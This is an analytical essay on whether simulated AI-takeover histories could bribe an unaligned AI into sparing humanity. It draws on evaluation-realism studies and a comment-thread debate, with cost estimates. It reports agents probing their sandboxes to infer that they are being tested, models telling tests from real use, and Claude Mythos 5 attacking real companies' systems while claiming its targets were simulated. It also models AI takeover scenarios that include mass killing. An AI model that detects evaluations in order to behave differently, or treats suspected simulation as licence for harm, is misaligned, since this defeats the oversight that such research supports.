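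AISI found subtler clues in one of its own sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where it tests AI agents. It asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out as much as it could about where it was running. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified AISI from domain names and security certificates, worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings, and reconstructed a history of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. Staff removed clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information from somewhere else. AISI adds that removing even more detail might not help, because an empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

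### What added realism achieved

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests more convincing by using more computation. One AI played the user and invented the results whenever the tested model used a tool. It drafted four versions of each move, revised each version twice using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and kept the one that looked most real.

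The tested model was shown a test transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the test half the time. The extra work raised the share of times it picked the test from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1 to 6 percent for GPT-5.5. That work cost about as much as lengthening each test from 30 turns to 235.

Running the model inside the real software programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, also helped. On coding tasks, this raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 percent, and combining the two techniques worked better still. But a gap remained even when a test began with the first message of a real coding session. More realistic tests also tended to drift from the scenario their designers wanted. Simulating an AI takeover might involve a similar conflict, since steering a society towards one could itself look suspicious.

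Williams and colleagues did much better by reusing real conversations. They cut off conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. In these replays, GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Coding sessions were harder to replay because the model might run commands that nobody ran in the original session. Williams and colleagues used another AI, the simulator, to invent the results of those commands. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared a real ending of a session with an invented one, it mistook the invented one for real 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator was given the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past results and read-only access to network services.

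That is the best reported result in this area, and it required a great deal of real material. A simulator with archives of a real past therefore has an advantage over one that has to invent everything. But the judge compared only the last stretch of each session, whereas a takeover history has to stay convincing for months or years.

### How much of this applies to a mature simulator

These testers used AIs that were roughly as capable as the ones they were testing. One of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Claude Opus 4.7 ran the tests, and the experiment measured how often the tested model found a test more realistic than the real thing. After eleven rounds of revision, that share rose from 3 to 11 percent when the tested model was also Opus 4.7, from 12 to 35 percent for the weaker Sonnet 4.6, and from 66 to 83 percent for the much weaker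 Haiku 4.5.

A civilization with a million-year head start would presumably be further ahead of a young AI than Opus 4.7 is of Haiku 4.5. But the experiment can't separate the effect of being weaker than the tester from the effect of being weak in absolute terms. A young AI would be very good at spotting inconsistencies, however far behind its simulator it was.

Today's models can also compare their tests with the enormous amount of real text they learned from, and they may have seen the tests as well. A simulated AI has known only its own world, so exam-style questions and remembered tests are poor analogies for whatever might reveal that its world is simulated.

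AISI's experience is a better analogy, because the people who built the sandbox did not know what clues they had left in it. Some of those clues existed only because the sandbox ran on AISI's own network, and a simulated planet need not have any such connection to the outside. The remark about emptiness applies more directly, because a simulation that leaves out too much may look empty in places where its builders did not expect anyone to look.

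The simulator could search for such mistakes before relying on a design. It could use Ahlqvist and colleagues' method and ask trial AIs, as capable as the young AI, to criticize a draft world. A simulated year takes so little computing that the simulator could run a great many rehearsals, although it would owe continued support to any conscious AIs and people it created for them.

The simulations don't all have to be convincing, because flaws that appear in only some of them do less harm. Suppose young AIs recognized simulations as well as GPT-5.2 recognized tests at the lower end of its range, and wrongly suspected 5.38 percent of real worlds of being simulated. With 1,000 simulated takeovers for every real one, 11 of the simulated AIs would find their world convincing. A real AI that found its world convincing should still think itself about 12 times more likely to be simulated than real.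 With Matolcsi's ten-planet reward, that AI would have reason to comply even if only one simulation in 10,000 were convincing.

At the upper end of GPT-5.2's range, it caught every test. A real AI with that ability would know it wasn't in a simulation and would have no reason to comply. Failed simulations could also waste resources. An AI that saw through one would know that good behaviour would be rewarded, so the simulator would have to either refuse it the reward or give away planets without influencing anyone in base reality.

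### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

An AI can also make the opposite mistake and take reality for a simulation. A real AI that suspects its world is simulated may spare humanity no matter how crude the actual simulations are, so the simulator benefits without making them more realistic. GPT-5.2 made a mild version of this mistake when it took 5.38 percent of real conversations for tests. Many of those conversations involved school assignments or people trying out what the model could do.

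A more serious case came to light in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration let the models reach the real internet, and they broke into real companies' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, saw genuine security certificates that it didn't recognize and took them as a sign of staging. It also thought that the date, 2026, proved it was in a simulation. Another model ran tests and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic later replayed that part of the run many times, and in 75 percent of the replays the model concluded that it was in a simulation.

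This gives some support to Matolcsi's view that an AI won't dismiss a simulation merely because it would be expensive to build. But the instructions had suggested the idea to the models, and Anthropic now thinks that their reasoning was biased. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only about 1 percent that way. Believing that it was in a simulation allowed it to carry on with its task. Under Matolcsi's scheme, an AI that wanted the whole planet would instead have a motive to believe that its world was real, and the same bias might lead it to that conclusion.

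Mythos 5's stated beliefs also affected its actions less than the scheme requires. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing malicious software, with added signs that the internet was real. The model said its target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, compared with about 11 percent without the signs, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays in both cases. A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet did stop it from using that route. Matolcsi's scheme needs an AI that changes its plans in response to a probability possibly as low as 9 percent, but Mythos 5 responded only to near certainty.

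Suspecting that it is in a simulation does not by itself make an AI gentle. Mythos 5 and the model that believed in the replica both justified their attacks by saying their targets were simulated. A young AI that reasoned the same way would feel free to do as it liked with humanity, unless it also expected someone outside the simulation to reward it for mercy.

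## How many histories are needed, and whether the number matters

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi lets the simulators choose the number of histories after they work out how likely civilizations like ours were to align their AI. A short formula gives the number needed for an AI that reasons by counting cases. But the number may not matter to an AI that adds up resources across all worlds.

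### The count for an AI that counts cases

Consider all the worlds in which a society resembling ours builds a powerful AI. Let p be the share of them that end with an aligned AI. (In the earlier paperclip example, p was the AI's probability of being in a simulation.) Suppose each successful world runs N takeover histories that nobody inside could tell from a real takeover, and each of the other worlds contains one real takeover. An AI that considers itself equally likely to be in any of these cases should put its chance of being in a simulation at:

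pN / (pN + 1 − p)

For 90 percent of takeovers to be simulated, there must be nine simulated takeovers for every real one. If a fraction p of worlds succeed, each of them must run N = 9(1 − p)/p histories. That is 81 histories if one world in ten succeeds, and about nine billion if one in a billion does. The total is nine histories per real takeover in both cases, but in the second far fewer civilizations run them.

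Ninety percent is also more than the ten-planet reward requires. The AI should already comply at the 1/11 threshold calculated earlier, which requires one simulated takeover for every ten real ones, or 90 times fewer histories. If one world in ten succeeds, one history from each successful world is enough.

The simulators would have to estimate p after the fact. One commenter suggests asking the aligned AI how good humanity's odds had been, and running many histories only if humanity had been lucky to succeed. The AI would have seen only its own civilization succeed, so it would have to reconstruct the odds. When success is rare, simulators who overestimate p by a factor of ten would run only a tenth of the histories they need.

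N would also rise if conquering AIs ran opposing simulations that reward ruthlessness, which Lucius Bushnaq describes in a comment on the post. If they ran M of these in each lost world, the simulators would need 1 + M times as many histories to keep the AI 90 percent confident that it was in one of theirs. If M were nine, N would rise from 81 to 810 when p is 0.1, and from nine billion to 90 billion when p is one in a billion.

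### Which worlds to include

Soares thinks p could be far lower than people's confidence suggests. He reasons in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in a separate branch of the universe. Someone might give humanity a 20 percent chance of aligning its AI because they don't know how hard the problem is, but that doesn't mean 20 percent of branches survive. If the problem is too hard for us, nearly every branch that starts from today fails, and if it is easy enough, nearly every branch succeeds.

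If survival took 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would survive. Soares says the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the losers, even if they spent everything they had. He later said that he chose 75 because it marks this threshold, and that he hadn't tried to estimate the true number.

Matolcsi replies that the count need not start from today. A civilization that split off from ours 200 years ago, or one that merely resembles ours, could adopt the same plan, as long as its people were unsure beforehand whether they would succeed. He also doubts that quantum chance matters so little. Greenblatt gives the example of Soares, whose birth depended on quantum events decades ago. If Soares's work lowers the risk of a takeover by even one part in ten billion, a few different quantum events back then could have changed humanity's odds by far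 more than one part in 2^75.

Soares agrees that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough for branches that split off 50 years ago. For a doomed Earth starting from today, his best guess is that 75 would not be enough, though he says he hasn't thought about it in detail.

Including more distant civilizations doesn't guarantee a high p either. Greenblatt imagines three alien species, each with an even chance of losing control of its AI, who agree that any survivor will use some of its resources to save the others. If their fates are independent, there is a 7/8 chance that at least one survives and saves the rest. Soares objects that failures are probably correlated, because if alignment is too hard for one species about as competent as ours, it is probably too hard for the others. He adds that distant survivors would have many lost civilizations to rescue and would have trouble working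 out which had really existed.

### Plausible histories and real ones

Soares explains this last difficulty with a box of gas. Someone squeezes the gas into a corner, lets it go, and comes back long after it has filled the box. They can easily write down a plausible arrangement of the particles from the pressure and temperature. But if they ran the physics backwards, almost none of the plausible arrangements would return to the corner, as the real gas would. Guessing where the particles were ten minutes ago and running the guess forward doesn't help much. They would have to start with the gas in its corner, which for a whole world means starting at the Big Bang.

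In the same way, a simulated takeover history could contain sensible engineers, politicians and wars, and still match nothing that happens in any branch. Soares measures the problem in bits. Suppose the simulators' guesses are more spread out than the real takeovers by k excess bits. With one excess bit, half of the simulated histories match a real one. With ten, about one in a thousand does. If only the matching histories count, N histories are worth only N/2^k, and reaching 90 percent takes:

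N = 9 × 2^k × (1 − p)/p

If half of all worlds succeed and k is 75, each successful world needs about 3 × 10^23 histories. Soares guessed that simulators who devoted whole stars to the problem might still have more than 50 excess bits, and he thought 1,000 was quite plausible. At 1,000 bits they would need about 10^302 histories, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

The commenter quetzal_rainbow makes a similar argument. If it takes 100 bits to specify which misaligned AI a society on Earth builds, the simulators need 2^100 histories, which the commenter puts at about 10^33. The correct figure is about 10^30, so rewards of ten planets each would total 10^31 planets instead of 10^34.

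The comment also calculates that the observable universe has enough matter for only 10^29 histories, so an AI would expect a thousandth of a planet in return for the one it gave up. This calculation divides the number of protons in the universe by the number of atoms in the Earth, but an average atom in the Earth contains about 27 protons and neutrons. With both corrections, the universe has enough matter for about 3 × 10^27 histories, and the AI expects about a forty-fifth of a planet. The offer still fails, but by much less than the comment suggests.

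### Whether a simulation has to match a real case

Matolcsi replies to quetzal_rainbow that it doesn't matter how many kinds of AI there could be. Each successful branch could use a quantum lottery to choose which AI to simulate, so different branches would simulate different AIs. A particular AI might then account for only one in 2^100 of both the real takeovers and the simulated ones, which would leave the ratio of real to simulated unchanged. The commenter avturchin argues similarly that a simulation that doesn't match our AI will match somebody else's.

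This answers the 100-bit argument but not Soares's, because a lottery among bad guesses would still pick histories that happen nowhere. Matolcsi replies to Soares that a simulated history doesn't have to match a real one, as long as the AI can't tell the difference. He imagines a universe with only two AIs, one in base reality and the other in a simulation run by aliens in another galaxy. One wants paperclips, the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds differ in many ways. Each knows that one of them is simulated, but not which, and that the simulated one will get ten planets if it gives up one. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, even though the aliens never copied the real AI.

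He also gives an example in which half of all worlds succeed and each of those runs two histories. An AI that knows only this should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, that its makers have two eyes, and the name of the man who built it. Each fact is somewhat surprising, but no more so in a simulation than in base reality, so the AI should stay at two-thirds unless it knows which facts are more common in real worlds.

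If Matolcsi is right, the formula should include only the excess bits that the AI can detect. An AI that knew no more than the simulators about which histories really happen would detect none, however bad the simulators' guesses were. If the AI could recognize all but one in a thousand simulated histories as unreal, k would be about ten, and at p = 0.1 the number of histories needed would rise from 81 to about 83,000.

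A young AI seems unlikely to know more than its simulators. It has seen only one takeover, its own, while they may have had millions of years to study other civilizations. Soares's gas example also counts against the AI, which would have to simulate the universe from the beginning to find out which histories really occur.

Soares answers that the AI can see that an orderly history since the Big Bang would explain its world very simply, and can accept that explanation without checking it. An AI without such a history would be wrong to reason this way, but no such AI exists. He also repeats that simulators have a vast number of histories to choose from, which makes any particular simulation less likely. He admits that his reasoning feels like an inelegant hack, and that nobody has a good theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should think about such questions.

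### What Soares conceded and what he kept

The two men agreed to bet $100 on the question and let judges decide. While they were drafting the terms, Matolcsi changed Soares's mind on two points, and Soares posted his concessions under the original post.

He accepted that the simulators' guesses need not be more spread out than reality in any way that matters. Simulations run on computers in real branches, so they are part of physical reality too. As described earlier, he also suggested that the simulators watch real alien civilizations, which would give them a sample of real AIs, with few or no excess bits.

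He also accepted that real AIs should take the deal even if the guesses were far too spread out, provided the simulations were compelling and the AIs could not predict any difference between what real and simulated AIs value. He called his earlier argument, that simulators must concentrate on the AIs that really exist, "straightforwardly incorrect".

The condition about values could matter. Suppose nearly all the simulated AIs wanted paperclips and most real ones wanted gold obelisks. A real AI that wanted obelisks could work out that hardly anybody was offering obelisks as a reward, even if its world looked just like a simulated one. Matolcsi thinks simulators could get the mix of values about right by simulating how such AIs come into being.

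Soares still thinks the scheme amounts to selling humanity to nearby aliens. If the simulators use real civilizations anyway, they don't need to hide. They could introduce themselves to the AI and offer to buy the people it had conquered, or stored copies of them. He expects many buyers to have purposes of their own, so the people they bought would be more likely to have a strange future than a pleasant one. But he now allows that the share of buyers who would be honouring a bargain is not vanishingly small. Matolcsi would still also run ordinary simulations, in case the AI eventually discovers there are no friendly aliens within reach.

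In a later comment, dxu argues that Soares shouldn't have conceded. If the simulators' guesses have many excess bits, nearly all the histories they could run match no real world. With 75 excess bits and a billion histories, the expected number of matches is about 3 × 10^-14. A reasoner with a good enough prior, meaning accurate expectations about which worlds physics produces before it looks at its own, could recognize its world as a real one that nobody had simulated and correctly conclude that it was not in a simulation.

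The argument relies, as dxu acknowledges, on a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which can tell a perfect simulation from a very good one. A young AI couldn't do this, and nobody has estimated how many excess bits it could detect. Soares largely agrees with dxu but thinks the issue doesn't matter, because the simulators could still use real aliens.

### An AI that adds up resources across all worlds

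Soares never withdrew his other objection, that the number of histories doesn't matter to an AI that cares about resources across all worlds. Such an AI can work out what would happen if every AI like it made the same choice and add up the results, without needing to guess which copy it is.

Let T be the total payment that each successful world makes, and c the cost to a real AI of sparing humanity, both as shares of a universe. If AIs of this kind spare humanity, they gain T in a share p of worlds and lose c in the rest. The offer is worth taking when:

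pT > (1 − p)c

This condition doesn't contain N. In their discussion, Greenblatt and Soares arrived at a rule that is almost identical when p is small. If humanity survives in one world out of X and offers one part in Y of its universe, the offer is worth 1/(XY) of a universe to the AI, which should accept if it would lose less than that by sparing humanity.

In Soares's example, survivors in one branch out of a billion run a trillion simulations so that the AI will think it is 1,000 times more likely to be in a simulation than not. An AI that added up resources would ignore this ratio, because the branches it controls contain about a billion times as much as the survivors own. Soares at first thought this made the offer worthless, but Greenblatt pointed out that the survivors were asking for only one planet. A billionth of a universe is worth far more than a planet, so the AI should accept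 if the survivors offer a large part of what they own, whether they run one simulation or a trillion.

The same rule applies to an AI that counts cases, as long as it wants to maximize its expected resources. If each of N histories earns a reward R, the total reward T is NR, and the AI should comply when pNR is greater than (1 − p)c. Doubling R therefore has the same effect as doubling N. Matolcsi agrees that such an AI would be indifferent between the simulators giving it ten planets a million times and giving it ten million planets once.

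### Why Matolcsi would run many histories anyway

Matolcsi prefers a million rewards of ten planets to one reward of ten million because he doesn't trust the first AI that takes over to reason consistently about small chances. People often ignore a small chance of an enormous prize. An AI with the same habit might dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of ten million planets but accept a 90 percent chance of ten. The number of histories would also matter to an AI that cared mainly about its own survival, because a larger reward couldn't make up for fewer histories.

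He thinks the AI might also follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its own action causes. If people in another world merely predict that a real AI will be merciful, its mercy doesn't cause them to reward it, so under this theory it has no reason to comply. But if the AI might be in a simulation, its mercy might cause the simulator to reward it. Its reason to comply then grows stronger as the chance of being in a simulation rises.

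Greenblatt doubts that an AI sophisticated enough to take simulation arguments seriously would follow causal decision theory. If it did, he thinks, others could also run simulations and bargain it out of everything it owned, and humanity would have to compete with them. Matolcsi replies that the other commenters are overconfident about how the first AI will reason, and that it might think of humanity's descendants as simulators first and spare humanity before making bad deals with others.

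Dividing the reward among many histories should not put off an AI that values resources by their total, and it might persuade one that doesn't. Matolcsi calls this "basically free". It does take little computing, but he leaves out the resources needed to look after the simulated people. A million histories with eight billion conscious people each would create 8 × 10^15 people, and the simulator would owe each of them a good afterlife. Dividing the reward would require few extra resources only if actors or people without conscious experience could fill most of those roles.

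### Whether predicting an AI is cheaper than running it

If only the total payment matters, the simulators need to find out which AIs would spare humanity and then pay for what those AIs value. Greenblatt thinks accurate prediction could replace simulation, and that some ways of predicting might not involve running the AI, which would remove the worry about creating conscious AIs.

Predicting an AI's decision could take much less computing than simulating a full history, if the simulator could work out what the AI would know when it decided and run only that day of its thinking. At 10^22 operations a second, a young AI performs about 9 × 10^26 operations in a day. A year of history with every human brain run in full takes nearly 300,000 times as many. But the full year already takes so little of a planet-sized computer's time that this saving hardly matters, and avoiding the upkeep of eight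 billion people would matter much more.

The simulators would still need to know which AIs real societies build and what those AIs want. Matolcsi thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that they would have to run some kind of simulation to learn this. But they might not need many simulations. If each successful world simulated one society chosen by lottery, and their guesses about such societies were good enough, together they would produce a representative sample of AIs.

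Trading by prediction also demands more of the AI, which has to predict how people in other worlds would respond to its choice. Greenblatt points out that an AI gives up the most by sparing humanity during the takeover and just afterwards, before it has become very good at such predictions. If its early decisions don't depend on what the other side would do, the other side has no reason to reward them. He thinks a binding promise from humanity might help, though other civilizations would have to make similar promises. A simulation requires less precise predictions about a distant civilization, because the AI only has to think it likely enough that somebody is simulating it and will reward it for sparing humanity.

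## The bill compared with the resources of the reachable universe

Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that a civilization that settled every galaxy it could reach could perform at least 10^85 operations. Simulating one year of a takeover history with every human brain run in full takes about 2.4 × 10^32 operations, so computing power would limit the scheme only if it ran an extremely large number of histories. The rewards would take far more resources than the simulations. How large they must be depends mainly on how long sparing humanity would delay the AI's expansion into space.

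### How fast matter can compute

A computer's energy limits its speed. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) starts from the quantum mechanical result that switching a bit from one state to another takes a minimum time, which gets shorter as the energy goes up. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, it has about 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't change the total rate, because each processor then runs more slowly.

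Real computers fall far short of this limit. Nearly all of their energy is in the mass of their particles and isn't used for computing, and they use billions of electrons to register a single bit. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach the limit, however ingenious they become.

Heat sets another limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature and less than a hundredth of that at the temperature of empty space. A chip that draws a kilowatt and performs 10^15 operations a second uses 10^-12 joules per operation. That is over 300 million times the room-temperature minimum for erasing one bit, although each operation involves many bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing, so a very advanced machine might use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

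The planet-sized computer used throughout these estimates performs 10^42 operations a second. If the planet has the Earth's mass, that is about 1.7 × 10^17 operations a second per kilogram. Lloyd's limit is about 3 × 10^33 times higher. *Simulation Inferences* notes that Bostrom thinks the designs behind his estimate are probably far from the best possible.

If such a computer erased one bit per operation at room temperature, it would use about 3 × 10^21 watts, roughly 14,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and turn it all into heat. A solid planet could not shed that much heat and stay cool, so the builders would have to spread the machine out around a star. The Sun's output could run more than 100,000 of these computers, but its planets together have only about 450 times the Earth's mass. To use all of that light, the builders would need lighter designs or matter taken from the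 star.

### The computing budget

Bostrom's total assumes that a civilization surrounds each star with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and runs computers close to Landauer's minimum. A star like the Sun would support about 10^47 operations a second. With about 10^20 stars, each shining for about 10^18 seconds, the total is 10^85 operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the equivalent as 10^58 emulated human lives. Bostrom intends both numbers as lower bounds.

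Other estimates per star differ widely. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* counts about 4 × 10^20 reachable stars but assumes 10^42 operations a second for each, which would give about 4 × 10^80 operations over the same period. A forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, gets 1.47 × 10^49 bits a second from the Sun, about 150 times Bostrom's figure, by assuming that the computer is as cold as empty space. To shed the Sun's heat at close to that temperature, the computer would need a surface about a third of a light-year in radius. A correction to the post adds that its estimate is only a lower bound, since a computer might use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

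*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) provides the best recent check on the number of stars. The region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calculates that it contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Together, the stars emit about 4 × 10^46 watts of light. At the energy per operation that Bostrom assumes, this would power 10^67 operations a second, the same rate that Bostrom's own figures imply.

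The volume a civilization can reach grows with the cube of its ships' speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light it would reach a thousandth as much matter as at nearly the speed of light. Starlight carries away less than 0.1 percent of the mass of the stars, but Ord notes that dropping matter into black holes converts 5.7 percent of it into light. A civilization that could do this would have over 50 times as much energy as one that relied on starlight.

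A simulator could also get more computing from the same energy by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic (2017) point out in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* that the universe is cooling and that erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, so a joule saved for the far future could do up to 10^30 times as much computing. Ord expects the temperature to stop falling in about 1.4 trillion years. He regards the gain as an upper bound, because nobody knows whether hardware could work at such temperatures, and other physicists have questioned the argument. Waiting would suit a simulator, since the AI inside has no way to learn the date outside, but it would not provide more planets to give away.

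These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the expansion of space, stays constant. If it thins out quickly enough, there may be no limit on how many galaxies a civilization can reach. If it grows stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies and planets apart.

### Runs and rewards as shares of the budget

The table uses Bostrom's 10^85 operations and the earlier estimate of 1.5 × 10^21 usable planets. The numbers of histories, rounded from the earlier calculations, are about 100 if one world in ten aligned its AI, about 10^10 if one in a billion did, and about 10^23 for Soares's example of 75 excess bits. Each history lasts one year, and the computation needed to run it includes the AI's own thinking. The rewards are calculated as if every AI complies.

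| | Runs with imitated people | Runs with every human brain | Rewards of ten planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories per second on a planet-sized computer | about 10^12 | about 4 × 10^9 | does not apply |
| Share of budget for 100 histories | 8 × 10^-54 | 2 × 10^-51 | 7 × 10^-19 |
| Share of budget for 10^10 histories | 8 × 10^-46 | 2 × 10^-43 | 7 × 10^-11 |
| Share of budget for 10^23 histories | 8 × 10^-33 | 2 × 10^-30 | about 670 times the whole budget |

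The computers around a single Sun-like star would take about eight years to run 10^23 histories with every brain simulated in full. If the simulators set aside one ten-millionth of their computing power, they could run about 4 × 10^45 histories.

The resources needed for the runs become a problem only if the simulator can't leave out the fine physics. If it had to follow every atom of the Earth, the same one ten-millionth would be enough for about 300,000 histories. At Vazza's coarser resolution, a single history would take 100,000 times the whole budget.

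The planets available for rewards run out much sooner. One ten-millionth of the planets is 1.5 × 10^14, enough to give ten each to about 1.5 × 10^13 AIs. All the planets would be enough for 1.5 × 10^20 AIs. Even for a single history, the reward takes far more resources than the simulation. Ten planets turned into computers and run for ten billion years could perform about 3 × 10^60 operations, or 10^28 times as many as simulating the history needs.

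With more histories than this, each AI would have to get less. If 10^23 AIs shared one ten-millionth of the planets, each would receive an asteroid about 20 kilometres across. An AI that cares only about its total resources across all worlds might accept that. But simulators would need that many histories only if nearly all of them failed to count. In the example of 75 excess bits, a real AI would put its chance of being in a simulation at 90 percent, so it would want at least a ninth of a planet in return for risking a whole one. Giving that much in each of 3 × 10^23 histories would take over 20 times as many planets as there are.

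Too many excess bits would therefore leave simulators without enough planets to offer. Suppose half of all worlds succeed and an AI must give up exactly one planet to spare humanity. By the same calculation, offering one ten-millionth of the planets would be enough for up to about 47 excess bits, and offering all of them would be enough for about 70. Soares's guess of more than 50 would exceed the smaller limit, and the 1,000 he considered plausible would exceed both. If Matolcsi is right that only the bits an AI can detect matter, the number that counts may be far lower.

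The upkeep of simulated people would take more resources than the run but far fewer than the rewards. Bostrom's totals imply about 10^27 operations for a century of emulated life. A simulated afterlife lasting a billion years for eight billion people would therefore take about 8 × 10^43 operations, or 80 seconds on a planet-sized computer. That is hundreds of billions of times the computation needed for the run, but a negligible fraction of the resources of ten planets. Upkeep would rival the rewards only if the simulators owed people physical planets to live on.

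### What a delay costs the AI

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi offers ten planets to an AI that leaves everyone alone, minus a deduction for any people it kills while taking over. The AI would still get two if it permanently left some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept them running as uploaded minds. It could earn another ten by improving the Earth in ways that people there did not object to.

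Ten planets would compensate an AI for losing the Earth, but sparing humanity might also delay its expansion into space. The fastest way to start expanding might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. By Ord's figures, a year's delay would put one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or about 3 × 10^11 planets, beyond the AI's reach. For an AI that expected to lose a year, ten planets would be about 30 billion times too few.

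Rival civilizations could increase the loss from a delay, because they would take whatever the AI was slow to claim. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would have reached the Earth already. He concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million of the resources the AI could otherwise claim. If rivals surrounded the AI at exactly that distance, the figure would be closer to three parts in 100 million, because a small percentage decrease in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times that percentage.

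Rivals that close would also leave the simulators with far fewer resources. If both sides expanded at the same speed and met halfway, the simulators would hold only about 500 galaxies. Those galaxies could still perform about 3 × 10^77 operations, so the runs would use only a small share of that computation, but rewarding 10^10 AIs with ten planets each would take about 0.2 percent of the simulators' planets.

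Matolcsi would find out how much each AI expected to lose and promise it significantly more. He thinks people could quite easily raise one ten-millionth of humanity's resources for this. Greenblatt suggests a total payment between one billionth and one ten-millionth of those resources. The next table uses the larger figure and the earlier payment condition, which requires the total reward times the share of worlds that succeed to exceed the AI's loss times the share that fail.

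| What the AI gives up by sparing humanity | Loss as a share of reachable resources | Share of worlds that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 7 × 10^-22 | 1 in 150 trillion |
| One month, with no rivals | 2 × 10^-11 | 1 in 6,000 |
| One year, with no rivals | 2 × 10^-10 | 1 in 500 |
| One year, at Matolcsi's limit for rivals | 10^-8 | 1 in 11 |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything | 10^-3 | 99.99 percent |

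The reachable universe has enough resources for the scheme even if people extremely rarely solve alignment, as long as the AI loses only a planet. If the AI instead loses a year to rivals, the scheme requires that people about as competent as us have a fairly good chance of solving alignment.

Nobody knows how long the delay would be. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in a reply to habryka, guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by about a month rather than a year. He puts the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Matolcsi would be surprised by a delay of more than a year. He thinks the AI might lose no time at all, because it could build its factories on Mars and would be wise to spend time solving its own alignment problem before launching probes it might lose control of.

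Ord makes a similar point about civilizations in general. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, the speed of the ships or the quality of what the civilization eventually does by just one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 percent of the galaxies. This reasoning would not persuade an AI that valued the near future more than the distant future, a possibility Greenblatt raises.

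Some AIs might care only about their own survival or about finishing some limited task, and these would need no planets. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI what it wanted if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. He would give it a 50 percent chance of getting what it wanted if it only spared people, and at most a 25 percent chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. He later accepted that other simulators might outbid humanity for AIs that reason this way.

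### When a delay could cost the AI its victory

habryka thinks these estimates leave out the main expense. While an AI holds back to protect people, somebody may build a hostile competitor, an asteroid may hit, or something else may disempower it. He also expects that starting from a planet it could not freely convert would cost the AI a non-trivial fraction of the future.

Ord's comparison also supports this objection. If gaining one part in five billion in the chance of success makes up for a year's delay, then any larger increase in the chance of defeat outweighs the galaxies the AI would lose by waiting a year. An AI that had only just taken over, with other laboratories close behind, could easily face a risk millions of times greater. At a risk of one in 1,000, a payment of one ten-millionth would be far too small unless nearly every world succeeded.

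Matolcsi accepts that the takeover could be very violent, and that his scheme would not stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they helped it win. But he denies that the AI would need to kill everyone, and doubts that hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step. Christiano thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but says a much stronger one could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. At a risk of one in a billion, a payment of one ten-millionth would be enough if about one world in 100 succeeded.

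So the amount of resources needed depends on when the AI decides. Greenblatt expects that getting it to change its takeover plans would take much more than one ten-millionth of the resources, and that strong competition between AIs would raise the amount further. An amount that simulators could easily offer might protect the people still alive once the AI was secure, but it would do little for those who died while the AI was fighting for control.

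### A small share of an enormous total

One ten-millionth of the reachable universe is about 2,000 galaxies, which could support 10^51 human lives by Bostrom's figures. If eight billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be only about 8 × 10^16 lives. Someone who values resources in proportion to their amount could therefore see giving up those galaxies as a terrible waste, even if it were certain to save the Earth.

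Matolcsi agrees that this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the most total happiness. Part of him shares that view, but he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks many people would give up some planets for that reason. They wouldn't need everyone's agreement. If the people alive today divided the universe equally, 80 of them could provide one part in 100 million by giving up their whole shares, and 800 could provide one part in ten million.

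Soares doubts that people would choose to give up the resources. He guesses that one big universe is worth more than twice as much as two small ones, so splitting resources between worlds would lose value even if the trade itself used no resources. Matolcsi replies that a good future should leave room for people who disagree. He also objects to anyone warning parents that AI will kill their children while being unwilling to give up a billionth of humanity's future resources to save them.

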